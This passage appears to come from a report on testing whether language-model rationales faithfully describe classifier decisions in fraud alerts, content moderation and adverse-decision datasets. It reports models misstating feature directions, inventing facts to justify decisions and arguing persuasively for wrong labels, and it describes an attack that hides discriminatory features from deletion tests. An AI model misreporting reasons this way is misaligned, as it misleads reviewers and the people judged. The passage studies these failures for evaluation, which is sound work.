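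Pratama and Tseng describe a loan application whose explanation combined several of these errors. The applicant was 34, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The classifier put the probability of default at 94%, and the size of the loan contributed by far the most to that prediction. The explanation written by Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, didn't mention the loan's size. It attributed the risk to home ownership status and to the applicant's age, income and plans for a venture, although the last three had lowered the predicted risk. Pratama and Tseng think Phi-2 followed general assumptions about credit instead of the attributions. They note that a single case can't establish how often this happens. It does show that telling a model to rely on the attributions doesn't ensure that it will.

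### Asking why a case is suspicious

The prompt can slant a rationale even if every fact in it is right. OCBC tells the explanation model to find "potential suspicious patterns or red flags" that explain the score. This is reasonable when the customer is a mule, but the model gets the same instruction when the customer is innocent, and has ten features it can use to make her look suspicious.

At OCBC's yield of 89%, about 11 in every 100 alerts are false alarms. With 302 alerts a month, about 33 customers are wrongly flagged each month, each with a written argument for suspecting them. These rationales aren't necessarily fabricated. One of OCBC's published examples cites money from 97 different people in 180 days as a sign of possible mule activity. A sports club treasurer who collected subscriptions through her own account could get a similar rationale, and it might correctly report why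 the classifier flagged her. But an analyst would learn more if it also mentioned whatever had lowered her score, such as small payments or many years with the bank.

Wording can also make a weak reason look stronger. Suppose F flagged the comment about the jumble sale because it names a religious group. If the rationale were "The comment names a religious group," a moderator would probably release the comment. But a model asked to identify the harassment might write "The comment singles out a religious group." That sentence refers to the same feature, but it makes an ordinary announcement sound hostile.

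In Van den Bulck and colleagues' study, 86% of the errors about direction presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Carelessness alone wouldn't obviously explain why so many errors favoured the decision. GPT-4o-mini even changed some facts to support the decision, telling employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few. But the study didn't test a neutral instruction, so this tendency could also come from the unfavourable label or from the models' general beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the study at reporting direction, rarely made this kind of error.

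OCBC's comparison of language models couldn't have revealed a slant, because all 20 test alerts involved confirmed mules. The evaluators gave higher marks when each red flag matched a recognised pattern of mule behaviour and when the rationale covered the important signals, especially unusually high values. Those standards are sensible when the customer is guilty, but if she were innocent, the rationale that made the strongest case against her would score highest under them.

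### Comparison with human confabulation

People also confidently give reasons that played no part in their decisions, which psychologists call confabulation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have affected them, nearly all said no.

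Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by looking for a plausible cause. In some of their experiments, observers who only heard about the situation gave much the same reasons as the people who had been in it. They allowed that such reports can be correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Similarly, an explanation model can be correct when it cites the insult and the newspaper runs G.

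In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Many explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details found only in the rejected photograph. These explanations were about as specific and certain as those for choices participants had made, so an explanation's tone gave little clue to whether it was true.

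The explanations are similar, but that doesn't show that they have the same cause. The shoppers were explaining their own decisions, so their failure raises questions about memory and self-knowledge. An explanation model in an escalation system never made the decision, so it has no memory of it. It is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who also had to infer someone else's reasons from the situation.

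A language model that explains its own answer is a closer parallel to the shoppers. Agarwal and colleagues describe a test in which a model judged whether a sentence about a footballer taking a throw-in was plausible. When the researchers swapped the order of the answer options, the model changed its answer and gave a new reason based on football, without mentioning the order.

The problem is also easier to fix than the comparison suggests. The newspaper can give its explanation model both F's weights and the features F found in the comment, and software can check the rationale against them. Nisbett and Wilson could not have given the shoppers a similar record of how position had affected their choice.

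## How can an explanation be tested against the classifier?

The newspaper can check a rationale about F by reading F's two weights. OCBC can't read a long series of decision trees over 280 features that way, but it can change a case, score it again and see how the score moves. Most tests of faithfulness rely on this kind of rescoring. It is far easier to do with a classifier than with a large language model that explains its own answers.

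Part of the difference is computing time. The fastest classifier that Majhi and colleagues timed took 3.4 milliseconds per case. At that speed, OCBC could keep or replace each of the ten features listed for an alert, in every possible combination, and score all 1,024 versions in about 3.5 seconds. Its explanation model takes 5.7 seconds to write one rationale. SHAP requires running the model many times, and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* gives this as the main reason researchers rarely apply SHAP to language models that classify.

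Tests that edit the input also give clearer results for a fixed classifier than for a large language model. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such tests are unreliable for large language models. The same input can produce different outputs, removing a comma can change the answer, and a model may still predict a sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses one. A trained classifier normally returns the same score for the same features, so any change in the score comes from the edit. The change can still be hard to interpret, because features can interact in LightGBM too.

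### Comparing the rationale with the attributions

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, check a rationale against its SHAP table in two stages. First, a separate language model, the extractor, lists the features that the rationale mentions. For each one it records:

- the value, such as "two days old"
- the direction, meaning whether the feature supposedly raised or lowered the score
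- the rank, meaning its place in the order of importance

A program then compares these entries with the table and calculates a separate accuracy for values, directions and ranks:

accuracy = number of claims that match the table ÷ (n − m)

Here n is the number of features the extractor found in the rationale, and m is how many of those features it could not extract that kind of claim for.

Suppose the newspaper's explanation model writes this about the comment that scored 0.58: "The main reason for the flag is that the account is only two days old. The wording also raised the score, and so did complaints from other readers."

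| Feature | Extracted from the rationale | In the SHAP table |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Rank 1, raised, two days | Rank 1, raised, two days |
| Text | Rank 2, raised, no value | Rank 3, lowered, no listed slur |
| Complaints | Rank 3, raised, no value | Rank 2, raised, three complaints |

Direction accuracy is 2/3. Rank accuracy is 1/3, because swapping two features counts as two errors. Value accuracy is 1/1, because the formula leaves out the two features whose values aren't in the rationale.

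The exclusion is reasonable, since a readable rationale needn't quote every number, but it means a rationale with very few claims can score well. "The account is two days old, which raised the score" would get 100% on all three measures without mentioning the complaints. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore measure completeness separately, as the share of the top three features that the rationale mentions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also leave out any extracted feature that the classifier doesn't have, so the formula would have nothing to score if the rationale cited only the threat to run someone out of town. Without a separate count of reasons that match no feature, the newspaper would miss the clearest fabrications.

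The extractor can also make mistakes. To test theirs, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values in 60 tables, then had a language model write a rationale from each. The extractor's entries revealed at least one error in each of the 60 rationales, but this is a fairly easy test because shuffling often puts several errors into one rationale. On 60 rationales written by people, the method reported eight errors. Seven were real mistakes or ambiguous wording, and one was the extractor's fault. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. They used an extractor from a company that had supplied none of the explanation models, since language models tend to favour text from models in their own family, and they didn't show it the SHAP values.

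Ordinary software should do the comparison, since *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites evidence that language models are weaker at verifying numbers than at judging broad qualities of a text. A program can also check more than the extracted claims. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), the average output, the cited contributions and a remainder must add up to the stated result, and every number in the prose must come from that sum. For the newspaper's comment, a rationale that cited the account and the complaints would pass with 0.10 + 0.31 + 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.58. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) sends any mismatches back to the explanation model as corrections, so the model can revise the text before anyone reads it.

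A SHAP table can't confirm a claim about why a feature matters, such as the OCBC explanation model's remark about using established accounts "for illicit purposes". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues extracted such claims as assumptions and tried to assess them by perplexity, which measures how improbable a sentence is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But it didn't rise consistently when language models wrote their own assumptions to fit false SHAP values, probably because the models made the assumptions sound sensible. Perplexity is therefore least useful for detecting the plausible inventions that would mislead a reviewer.

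These checks all assume that the table is right, but attribution methods often disagree about the same case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which named this problem, compared six methods and found median rank correlations below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Some disagreement is expected, because the methods may be measuring different things. Before treating a disagreement as a fault, an auditor should check that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features and replace missing features in the same way. The two SHAP tables for F in the previous section fail the last condition, because they used different reference comments.

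Sign agreement is one partial safeguard. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines it as the share of the most important features to which two explanation methods give the same direction. If a rationale's claim about direction holds under only one of two suitable methods, the newspaper has to test the claim on the classifier itself.

### Deleting the cited features

A more direct test is to remove the features that the rationale cites and score the case again. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that highlight the evidence for their answers, uses two measures of this kind. With f as the classifier's score and x as the case, they are:

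comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the cited features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the cited features alone)

If the cited features drove the score, removing them should lower it a lot, and keeping only them should lower it very little. The first drop is called comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency, so a good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

The newspaper's two candidate classifiers gave "The Methodists on the council are idiots" the same score. F relies mainly on the group name and G only on the insult, so deletion separates them:

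| Features left in the comment | Score from F | Score from G |
|---|---|---|
| Group name and insult | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Group name only | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Insult only | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Suppose the rationale cites the insult as the reason. Under G, comprehensiveness is 0.70 and sufficiency is 0, which strongly supports the rationale. Under F, removing the insult lowers the score only from 0.82 to 0.62, so comprehensiveness is 0.20 and F still flags the comment. Keeping only the insult lowers the score to 0.27, so sufficiency is 0.55. If the rationale cited the group name instead, comprehensiveness under F would be 0.55 and sufficiency 0.20.

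*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses a simpler version that records only whether the label changes. This would suit a customer of Hive, who can submit edited text but gets back only one of four severity levels. But it is cruder, because it would count the insult as irrelevant to F even though the insult raised the score.

For cases that score very high, log-odds are a better measure of a reason's effect than the score. Subtracting 1 from F's log-odds of 1.5 lowers the score by 0.20, but the same change at log-odds of 4 lowers it by only 0.03, from 0.98 to 0.95. OCBC escalates cases above 0.8, so measuring drops in the score would make many real reasons look trivial.

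Deletion can also miss a reason when either of two features is enough to produce the decision. Suppose a classifier flags any comment containing a listed insult, and a comment contains two. Deleting either one leaves the comment flagged, although together they are the whole reason for the flag. The newspaper should delete the cited features together as well as one at a time.

#### What counts as deletion?

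Many classifiers can't run with a feature missing. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) points out this problem for logistic regression, which expects an input of fixed size. As with SHAP, software has to substitute a value for the feature, and the result depends on which value it uses. Zero can be a bad choice. If the newspaper replaced the account's age with zero days, the account would look even newer and the score might go up. An average age would be more sensible.

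Replacing one feature at a time can also create a case that could never occur. OCBC counts activity over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. An analyst might reduce the number of people who sent money in the past 180 days from 97 to 10, but leave the number for the past 30 days at 40. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that a complex model can behave unpredictably on unrealistic inputs. It also describes an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on such inputs to hide its use of undesirable features on real ones. An operator could in principle build a discriminatory classifier that passed a deletion test.

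Researchers have several partial remedies. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) compares each deletion with removing the same amount of randomly chosen material. If removing three random features lowers a customer's score as much as removing the three cited ones, the drop is poor evidence for the rationale. The same paper describes ROAR, which retrains the model on the reduced inputs so that they resemble its training data, but this tests the retrained classifier rather than the one that flagged the customer. For text, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes masking part of each word's numerical representation instead of removing the whole word.

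Masking tests are also harder to interpret on long texts. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) masked the words that language models had cited as evidence of forced labour in news articles. As more words were masked, the models' preference for the correct answer fell and then partly recovered. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing an influential phrase can change the meaning of the remaining evidence. The first few deletions are therefore likely to be the most informative.

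A good average score on these measures doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that manipulating a model's confidence on the edited inputs can raise both scores without changing its predictions or explanations.

### Making the edits that the rationale implies

The newspaper can also write a realistic new comment for which the rationale implies a particular outcome, instead of deleting words. If the insult was the main reason for the flag, F should pass "The Methodists on the council are mistaken" and flag "The people on the council are idiots." F instead flags the first, with a score of 0.62, and passes the second, with a score of 0.27. These scores match the deletion test because F checks for only two features. A classifier that processes whole sentences might give a misleading score to the broken sentence "The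 Methodists on the council are", and a realistic comment would avoid that problem.

Edits can also test more complicated claims. OCBC's rationales attributed risk to several factors "combined", and the bank could check this by changing two factors separately and then together. Call them A and B. With all scores in log-odds, their interaction is:

(original − without A) − (without B − without both)

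For F, with A as the insult and B as the group name, this is (1.5 − 0.5) − (−1 − (−2)) = 0. The insult adds the same amount whether or not the comment names a group, so the two features don't interact. In probabilities the result would be about 0.05, but only because of the curve that turns log-odds into scores. For LightGBM the result could be well above zero, which would give some support to a rationale about factors working together.

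This kind of test works only if the rationale implies that a particular edit to the input would change the score. For example, "Many different people sent money to this account" implies that fewer senders would lower the score, which an analyst can check. A rationale like "The pattern is consistent with mule activity" can't be tested this way because it doesn't imply any particular edit.

One successful edit is weak support even for a specific claim. Under F, replacing "Methodists" with "people" removes the flag, which fits a rationale about religious groups but would also fit a classifier that reacted only to the word "Methodists". The newspaper would have to try "Catholics", "Sikhs" and others to tell these apart, which is practical because rescoring takes little effort.

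### Can a reader predict the classifier?

A moderator reads a rationale partly to learn what the classifier will do with other comments. Simulatability measures this as the reader's ability to predict the classifier's output. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, test it in two phases. The reader first sees the original case, the model's answer and an altered case, and predicts the model's answer to the altered case. The reader then makes the prediction again with the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the same comparison and add a normalized version:

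gain = accuracy with the rationale − accuracy without it

normalized gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the rationale)

If a rationale raises a reader's accuracy from 60% to 80%, the gain is 20 percentage points and the normalized gain is 0.5, because the reader now avoids half the earlier mistakes. A rise from 90% to 95% also gives 0.5. A negative gain means the rationale misled the reader. At the newspaper, someone who was told that F flagged the council comment for its insult would probably predict that F would not flag the jumble sale announcement, and would be wrong.

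If the altered cases differ too much from the original, the reader has to guess about things the rationale never covered. If nearly all of them get the same label, the reader can predict most labels correctly without a rationale. Mayne and colleagues choose real records that differ from the original in at most two features, with a mix of true outcomes. Using real records avoids impossible customers and allows for features that change together. This method worked for datasets whose features had only a few possible values each. OCBC would struggle to find two customers who matched on 278 of 280 features, so it would need a looser definition of a similar case.

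A rationale can also help a reader by teaching her about the subject instead of the classifier. Hong and Roth checked for this by using one language model's reasoning to predict another's answers. The reasoning still helped, but less than when the reasoning and answers came from the same model. In one comparison, the average gain was 18.2 points across models and 24.0 within the same model. The newspaper could run a similar check with F and G. A rationale for F should improve predictions of F more than predictions of G. If it helps equally with both, it probably contains general knowledge about harassment.

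*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) lets the reader decline to predict when an explanation doesn't settle the new case. It then separately measures precision (whether the reader's predictions are right) and generality (how widely the explanation applies). A vague rationale, such as "the comment contains something the classifier associates with harassment", would have very little generality.

Simulatability depends on the reader as well as the rationale. If a moderator ignores a faithful rationale because it is too technical, the test will show no gain. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as readers in the two phases. Language models can make thousands of predictions cheaply, but the newspaper would also need some predictions from its own moderators.

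The test can also show whether an explanation model is worth having. Hong and Roth gave a judge model the passage that most influenced a question-answering model, either in a fixed template or as a sentence rewritten by GPT-4o-mini. The template with the full influential sentence raised the judge's accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while the more fluent rewrite raised it by only about 2. The result comes from questions about Wikipedia passages, so it may not apply to fraud scores. A bank could run the same comparison with its own rationales and drop the explanation model if a template did better.

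### Comparing causal effects with mentions

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a test that compares what influences a language model's answers with what its explanations mention. The test looks at the influence of concepts, such as a candidate's age or gender, rather than single words.

An auxiliary language model lists the concepts in a question and suggests other values for them. It then rewrites the question, changing or removing one concept and keeping everything else the same. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

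The method turns this comparison into three quantities:

- The causal effect of a concept is the average difference between the model's answers before and after an edit. Matton and colleagues measure it with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
- The explanation-implied effect is the average share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, across the original and edited questions.
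- Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 when the explanations mostly mention the concepts with the largest effects.

The newspaper could apply a simpler version to its classifiers. The explanation model could write many rationales for the council comment, and the newspaper could measure each concept's effect as the change in log-odds when it removes that concept.

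| Concept | Effect on F | Effect on G | Share of rationales that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious group | 2.5 | 0 | 20% |
| Insult | 1 | 3.5 | 95% |
| Local council | 0 | 0 | 30% |

The correlation is about −0.24 for F and 0.99 for G, although the rationales are the same. The table also shows that the rationales usually omit the religious group, which has the largest effect on F. A deletion test that removed only the cited features could miss this kind of omission.

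Three concepts are too few for a stable correlation. Matton and colleagues handle this by pooling information across questions, assuming that related concepts have effects of similar size. They needed 50 responses for each version of a question, and the cost limited them to 30 questions per dataset. The newspaper would need only one score for each edited comment, so most of the expense would come from generating the edits and rationales.

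The auxiliary model sometimes makes mistakes, and the method can fail when concepts are correlated. When Mayne and colleagues applied it to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients. They also object that changing one concept at a time can't reveal how concepts work together. The correlation also ignores direction, so a rationale that cited the right feature but wrongly claimed it lowered the score would count as a correct mention. The newspaper would still have to check the claimed directions against the attributions.

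### Asking for the opposite reasons

The swapped-label check tests the explanation model without rescoring anything. The newspaper submits the same comment twice, once with the label "harassment" and once with "not harassment", and asks for an explanation each time. If moderators find the two explanations equally convincing, they can't tell whether a label is right by how convincing its explanation is.

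Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) tried the wrong-label half of this test in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*. They asked language models to argue for the second-best answer to 500 commonsense questions, and paid people to rate how convincing that answer was before and after reading the argument. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5 with GPT-4's arguments, and by 0.10 or less with those from two other models. The prompt told the models to convince the audience, so a neutral request might have had a smaller effect. The newspaper would also need ratings for the correct label, to see whether arguments for correct and incorrect labels are equally persuasive.

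Language models may be poor substitutes for people as raters here. One of the three that Ajwani and colleagues tried gave the same score after every argument in part of the test. The newspaper should run the check on comments like those it escalates, because the choice of cases can affect how well each side can be argued. Ajwani and colleagues found it almost impossible to argue that one sentence contradicts another when it actually follows from it, so they used a neutral label instead. An obvious threat might be just as hard to defend as harmless, while a borderline comment could support good arguments on both sides.

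The check can't show that a particular rationale is false. The explanation model might write a convincing argument for either label and still give G's real reason when the label is "harassment". If the prompt contains attributions, swapping only the label makes it contradict them, and a careful explanation model would report that the listed features don't support the label.

When the prompt includes attributions, a tester can change the SHAP table instead. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the direction of every listed feature and inverted the features' order of importance. A model that followed the table should have reversed every direction in its explanation. Some models restored the original direction about 30% of the time, perhaps because the false table clashed with general knowledge, such as the belief that failing classes is bad for a student. When the true direction is also the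 obvious one, a match between the rationale and the true table is weaker evidence that the model used the table, because it might have written the same thing without it.

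## How often do generated explanations misstate the classifier?

The error rate depends heavily on which language model writes the explanation. On 29 and 30 October 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues at the University of Antwerp had five language models explain the same 400 decisions. The best model was wrong about whether a feature counted for or against the person in 1.4% of its claims, and the worst in 28.8%.

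### Five models and 400 adverse decisions

The researchers trained a classifier on each of four public datasets. All four classifiers were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. From each dataset they took 100 people who had received an adverse decision:

- applicants for loans in 1970s Germany, refused credit as bad risks
- employees of private companies in Saudi Arabia, denied promotion because the classifier predicted they would leave
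- students at two Portuguese secondary schools, sent to remedial classes because it predicted they would fail
- law school applicants, rejected because it predicted they would fail the bar exam

The last three consequences are hypothetical, since the classifiers only made the predictions.

Each prompt contained the top three features, the person's full record, an explanation of what positive and negative SHAP values meant, and typical values for people who had received the favourable outcome. The language model had to explain the decision in at most 250 words, including how each of the three features had pushed the prediction. All the right answers were in the prompt, so the errors came from the writing step alone. The study takes the SHAP values as correct, as does any check against a SHAP table.

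A separate language model extracted the claims, and a program scored them as described in the previous section. These are the averages across the four datasets:

| Explanation model | Values right | Directions right | Ranks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral-14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
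| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five models were good at copying numbers. They gave the predicted probability correctly in every rationale, except for some that Ministral-14B wrote about the Saudi employees. But correct figures are only weak evidence that the reasons given with them are correct. GPT-4o-mini got more than 95% of the values right but misreported more than a quarter of the directions.

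Of the rank errors, 82% were mild because they only put the right three features in the wrong order. Direction errors are more serious because they present a fact in someone's favour as counting against her, or the reverse.

The table also understates how many rationales contain a mistake, because each rationale makes several claims. If a rationale states three directions, the share of rationales with at least one wrong direction lies between the error rate and three times the error rate, depending on how often errors fall in the same rationale. The range is 1.4% to 4.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 29% to 86% for GPT-4o-mini. For a bank with 302 alerts a month, like OCBC, Claude's range would mean 4 to 13 rationales a month with a wrong direction. OCBC's rationales can draw on ten features instead of three, so they have more opportunities for error.

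In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 wrote 100 rationales covering four features each. It got 99.0% of values, 95.8% of directions and 90.0% of ranks right, but 31 of the rationales contained at least one error. That 31% is probably a little high for this model, because the researchers chose the worst of four runs and the extraction model sometimes reported errors that weren't there.

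In the Antwerp study, 86% of the direction errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a "plausible falsehood" because it sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. The two small models, Ministral-14B and GPT-4o-mini, made this error with between 51% and 59% of the favourable features they were given, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

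Together, these percentages imply that roughly 40% of the listed features were favourable. A model that ignored the SHAP values and called every feature a reason for the decision would therefore have been right about 60% of the time, not much worse than GPT-4o-mini's 71.2%.

### When expectations override the data

One cause of these errors is a language model's prior assumptions about what a feature should mean. In the clearest case, described earlier, GPT-4o-mini reversed the favourable effect of one to five years' work experience for 37 of 39 Saudi employees. That error is too regular to be random, so running the model again would probably repeat it, and agreement between two runs would be no evidence that the rationale was right.

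In the German loan data, three values that sound bad for an applicant lowered the predicted risk: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". In one of the prompts, over 40% of the approved borrowers had a "critical" history. GPT-4o-mini never described these values correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. The three values accounted for 43% of all direction errors on this dataset. GPT-4o-mini also named the checking account as the most important feature whatever its rank, apparently reflecting an assumption that banks care most about it.

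*An Agentic Approach* found the same thing with DeepSeek-V3. According to the rationale for one student, the lack of family support had lowered the predicted chance of passing, when it had in fact raised it.

Errors of this kind make it hard to apply one operator's average error rate to another. With the same instructions, GPT-4o-mini got 89.2% of directions right for the law school applicants but only 60.5% for the loan applicants. A bank whose classifier mostly matches common sense would measure a low error rate. If retraining then gave some features a surprising effect, the error rate could rise sharply even though the language model and prompt stayed the same.

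### When nothing supports the decision

The second cause is that the prompt contains no reason for the outcome. For example, the students sent to remedial classes had three favourable features, but Mistral Large and Ministral-14B described some of these as problems.

GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for Saudi employees that wrongly described people with outside job offers as having received few. It had replaced their answer with the most common answer among promoted employees, and it then described the supposed shortage of offers as a possible sign that they lacked confidence in their present job. A reviewer who had only the rationale would not know that the claim about offers was false, though the employee would.

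This error also depended on personal details in the prompt that should have been irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini replaced the value in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the employee's gender, age and health, which the classifier had not used, and in 20 of 38 when the researchers removed those details. The researchers don't explain the change. An operator that removed personal details to protect customers' privacy would have no reason to expect more false statements about job offers, so it would need to test the rationales again after any such edit.

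### Who receives the wrong reasons

A language model can treat men and women alike and still give women more false explanations, if the facts that trigger its mistakes are more common among women. In the Saudi data, 53% of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. GPT-4o-mini nearly always misdescribed that range. As a result, it stated the right direction of the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men.

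The gap between younger and older employees was similar. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified the most important feature for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of those over 30. In the younger group, 69% had one to five years of experience, compared with 16% of the older group. To test whether the age label itself mattered, Van den Bulck and colleagues relabelled the younger employees as older and left the rest of their records unchanged. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 34% to 32%, so hiding employees' ages from the explanation model would not have closed the gap.

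GPT-4o-mini's explanations were also less accurate for women applying for loans. The checking account was the top feature for 57% of men but only 38% of women, so a model that always put it first was right about the top feature for 90% of men and 65% of women. Students in poor health were more likely to have three favourable features and still receive an adverse decision (44%, compared with 25% of other students). Ministral-14B got 56% of the directions right in their rationales, compared with 75% for students in better health.

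The study found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness between groups or versions of the prompt, after correcting for the number of comparisons. None involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made too few errors for a clear difference to appear. With only 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's rationales did differ for some applicants in what they left out. When the prompt included race, 38% of non-white law school applicants received a rationale stating that their race and gender had played no role in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. The statement was true, but it took up part of the 250 words, and rationales that included it mentioned fewer of the applicant's other features (10.7%, compared with 23.6%). A check only for false claims would pass all of these rationales.

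More expensive models were generally more faithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while GPT-4o-mini cost $0.30 and Ministral-14B $0.10. For a bank, confidentiality may matter more than price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 are available only through outside companies, so a bank that can't send customer data to those companies has to run an open model itself. Ministral-14B is small enough for that, but it was one of the two least faithful models. OCBC runs a much larger open model on its own hardware, but the Antwerp study did not include it.

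### OCBC's test on twenty alerts

In OCBC's comparison of three open models on 20 alerts, evaluators who didn't know which model had written a text scored it from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues report these averages:

| Explanation model | Factual accuracy | Fit with known mule behaviour | Completeness | Red flags per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.90 | 2.80 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.65 | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.35 |
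| Gemma-3-27B | 2.55 | 2.75 | 2.80 | 3.55 |

GPT-OSS-120B, the model OCBC chose, was also the fastest. Its lead in accuracy may come partly from listing fewer red flags, which leaves fewer chances for error. Qwen's explanations covered more of the important signals but were more likely to contain made-up SHAP values or misstated percentiles.

An average score of 4.20 isn't enough to work out how many rationales were wrong. The average would be 4.20 if 16 rationales had scored 5 and the other four had scored 1, which would mean a fifth were badly wrong. It would also be 4.20 if four had scored 5 and 16 had scored 4, in which case most would have a small flaw and none a serious one. The bank would need to respond differently in each case, and the published averages don't show which is closer to the truth.

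Some of the errors the evaluators found were large. The two common errors described earlier, SHAP values exaggerated by up to ten times and misread credit-to-debit ratios, appeared in all three models. In response, OCBC tightened the prompt and arranged for its experts to review rationales periodically, but Zhang and colleagues give no scores showing whether the errors became rarer. They acknowledge that a rationale can still sound plausible while subtly misrepresenting the SHAP values.

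The accuracy standard may also have missed the most common error in the Antwerp study. It required correct numbers, percentiles and feature descriptions, and every cited feature had to be among the ten in the prompt, but the published version doesn't mention whether a feature raised or lowered the score. A rationale could list a feature that had lowered the customer's score as a red flag, report its value correctly, and still meet every stated requirement.

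All 20 customers were confirmed mules, so the test also doesn't measure how often explanations are wrong for false alarms. A real mule's account usually contains plenty of true reasons for suspicion, but a wrongly flagged customer's account may contain few. The Antwerp student cases suggest that some models invent reasons when there are few true ones. OCBC could test for this with fairly little effort. At about 33 false alarms a month, its analysts would collect 20 in under three weeks, and the same evaluators could score those rationales against the same standard, with direction added.

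### Two published rationales

Zhang and colleagues publish two of the rationales that OCBC's analysts received. In both cases the analyst confirmed that the customer was a mule. Each rationale contains a statement that may misdescribe the classifier.

In the first text, the customer has five open accounts and opened the latest fairly recently. The same text refers to "established accounts" and gives a figure of 32 years, which could be the customer's age instead of their time with the bank.

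Age is the more likely reading, judging by which features usually matter most. Across 400 scored customers, the three most influential were days since the customer's birth, number of open accounts, and days since the latest account opening. The rationale mentions the second and third. If the prompt also included the first, as it usually would, a value of about 11,700 days would come out as 32 years. The model might also have produced the odd phrase "has been around" if it misinterpreted the number of days since birth.

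This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues don't publish the input for this alert or say that the rationale contains a mistake. The prompt also described each feature, which should have made such a confusion less likely. If the inference is right, the customer was a 32-year-old with several accounts, one of them recent, and the remark about established accounts was false. The analyst could have checked this by looking up the customer's date of birth.

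The second rationale correctly cites facts that would worry any analyst, such as money from 97 different people in 180 days and payments to nine countries. It then adds "a relatively low total transaction value" as another sign of mule activity. Zhang and colleagues found in their own analysis that low transaction activity and small incoming amounts consistently lowered the predicted risk. If that was also true of this customer, the rationale presented a feature that lowered the risk score as a reason for suspicion, as the small models did in the Antwerp study. Only the SHAP values for the alert could confirm this, because the general pattern may not hold for one customer.

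### Older tests and newer models

Earlier studies reported much higher accuracy. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o turn SHAP values into short texts about house prices, school results, poisonous mushrooms and PDF files that might contain malware. They tried 13 versions of the prompt on 169 sets of SHAP values and used GPT-4o again to grade each text as accurate or inaccurate. With a plain instruction and no examples, the texts got a perfect average score for accuracy.

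Readers may prefer a particular style, so the researchers also gave GPT-4o sample texts to imitate. A single hand-written sample improved the style a great deal, but accuracy fell to 82% of the maximum. Accuracy rose to 95% when they added three more samples that the grader had already approved. An operator that changes a prompt to make its rationales read better should therefore measure accuracy again.

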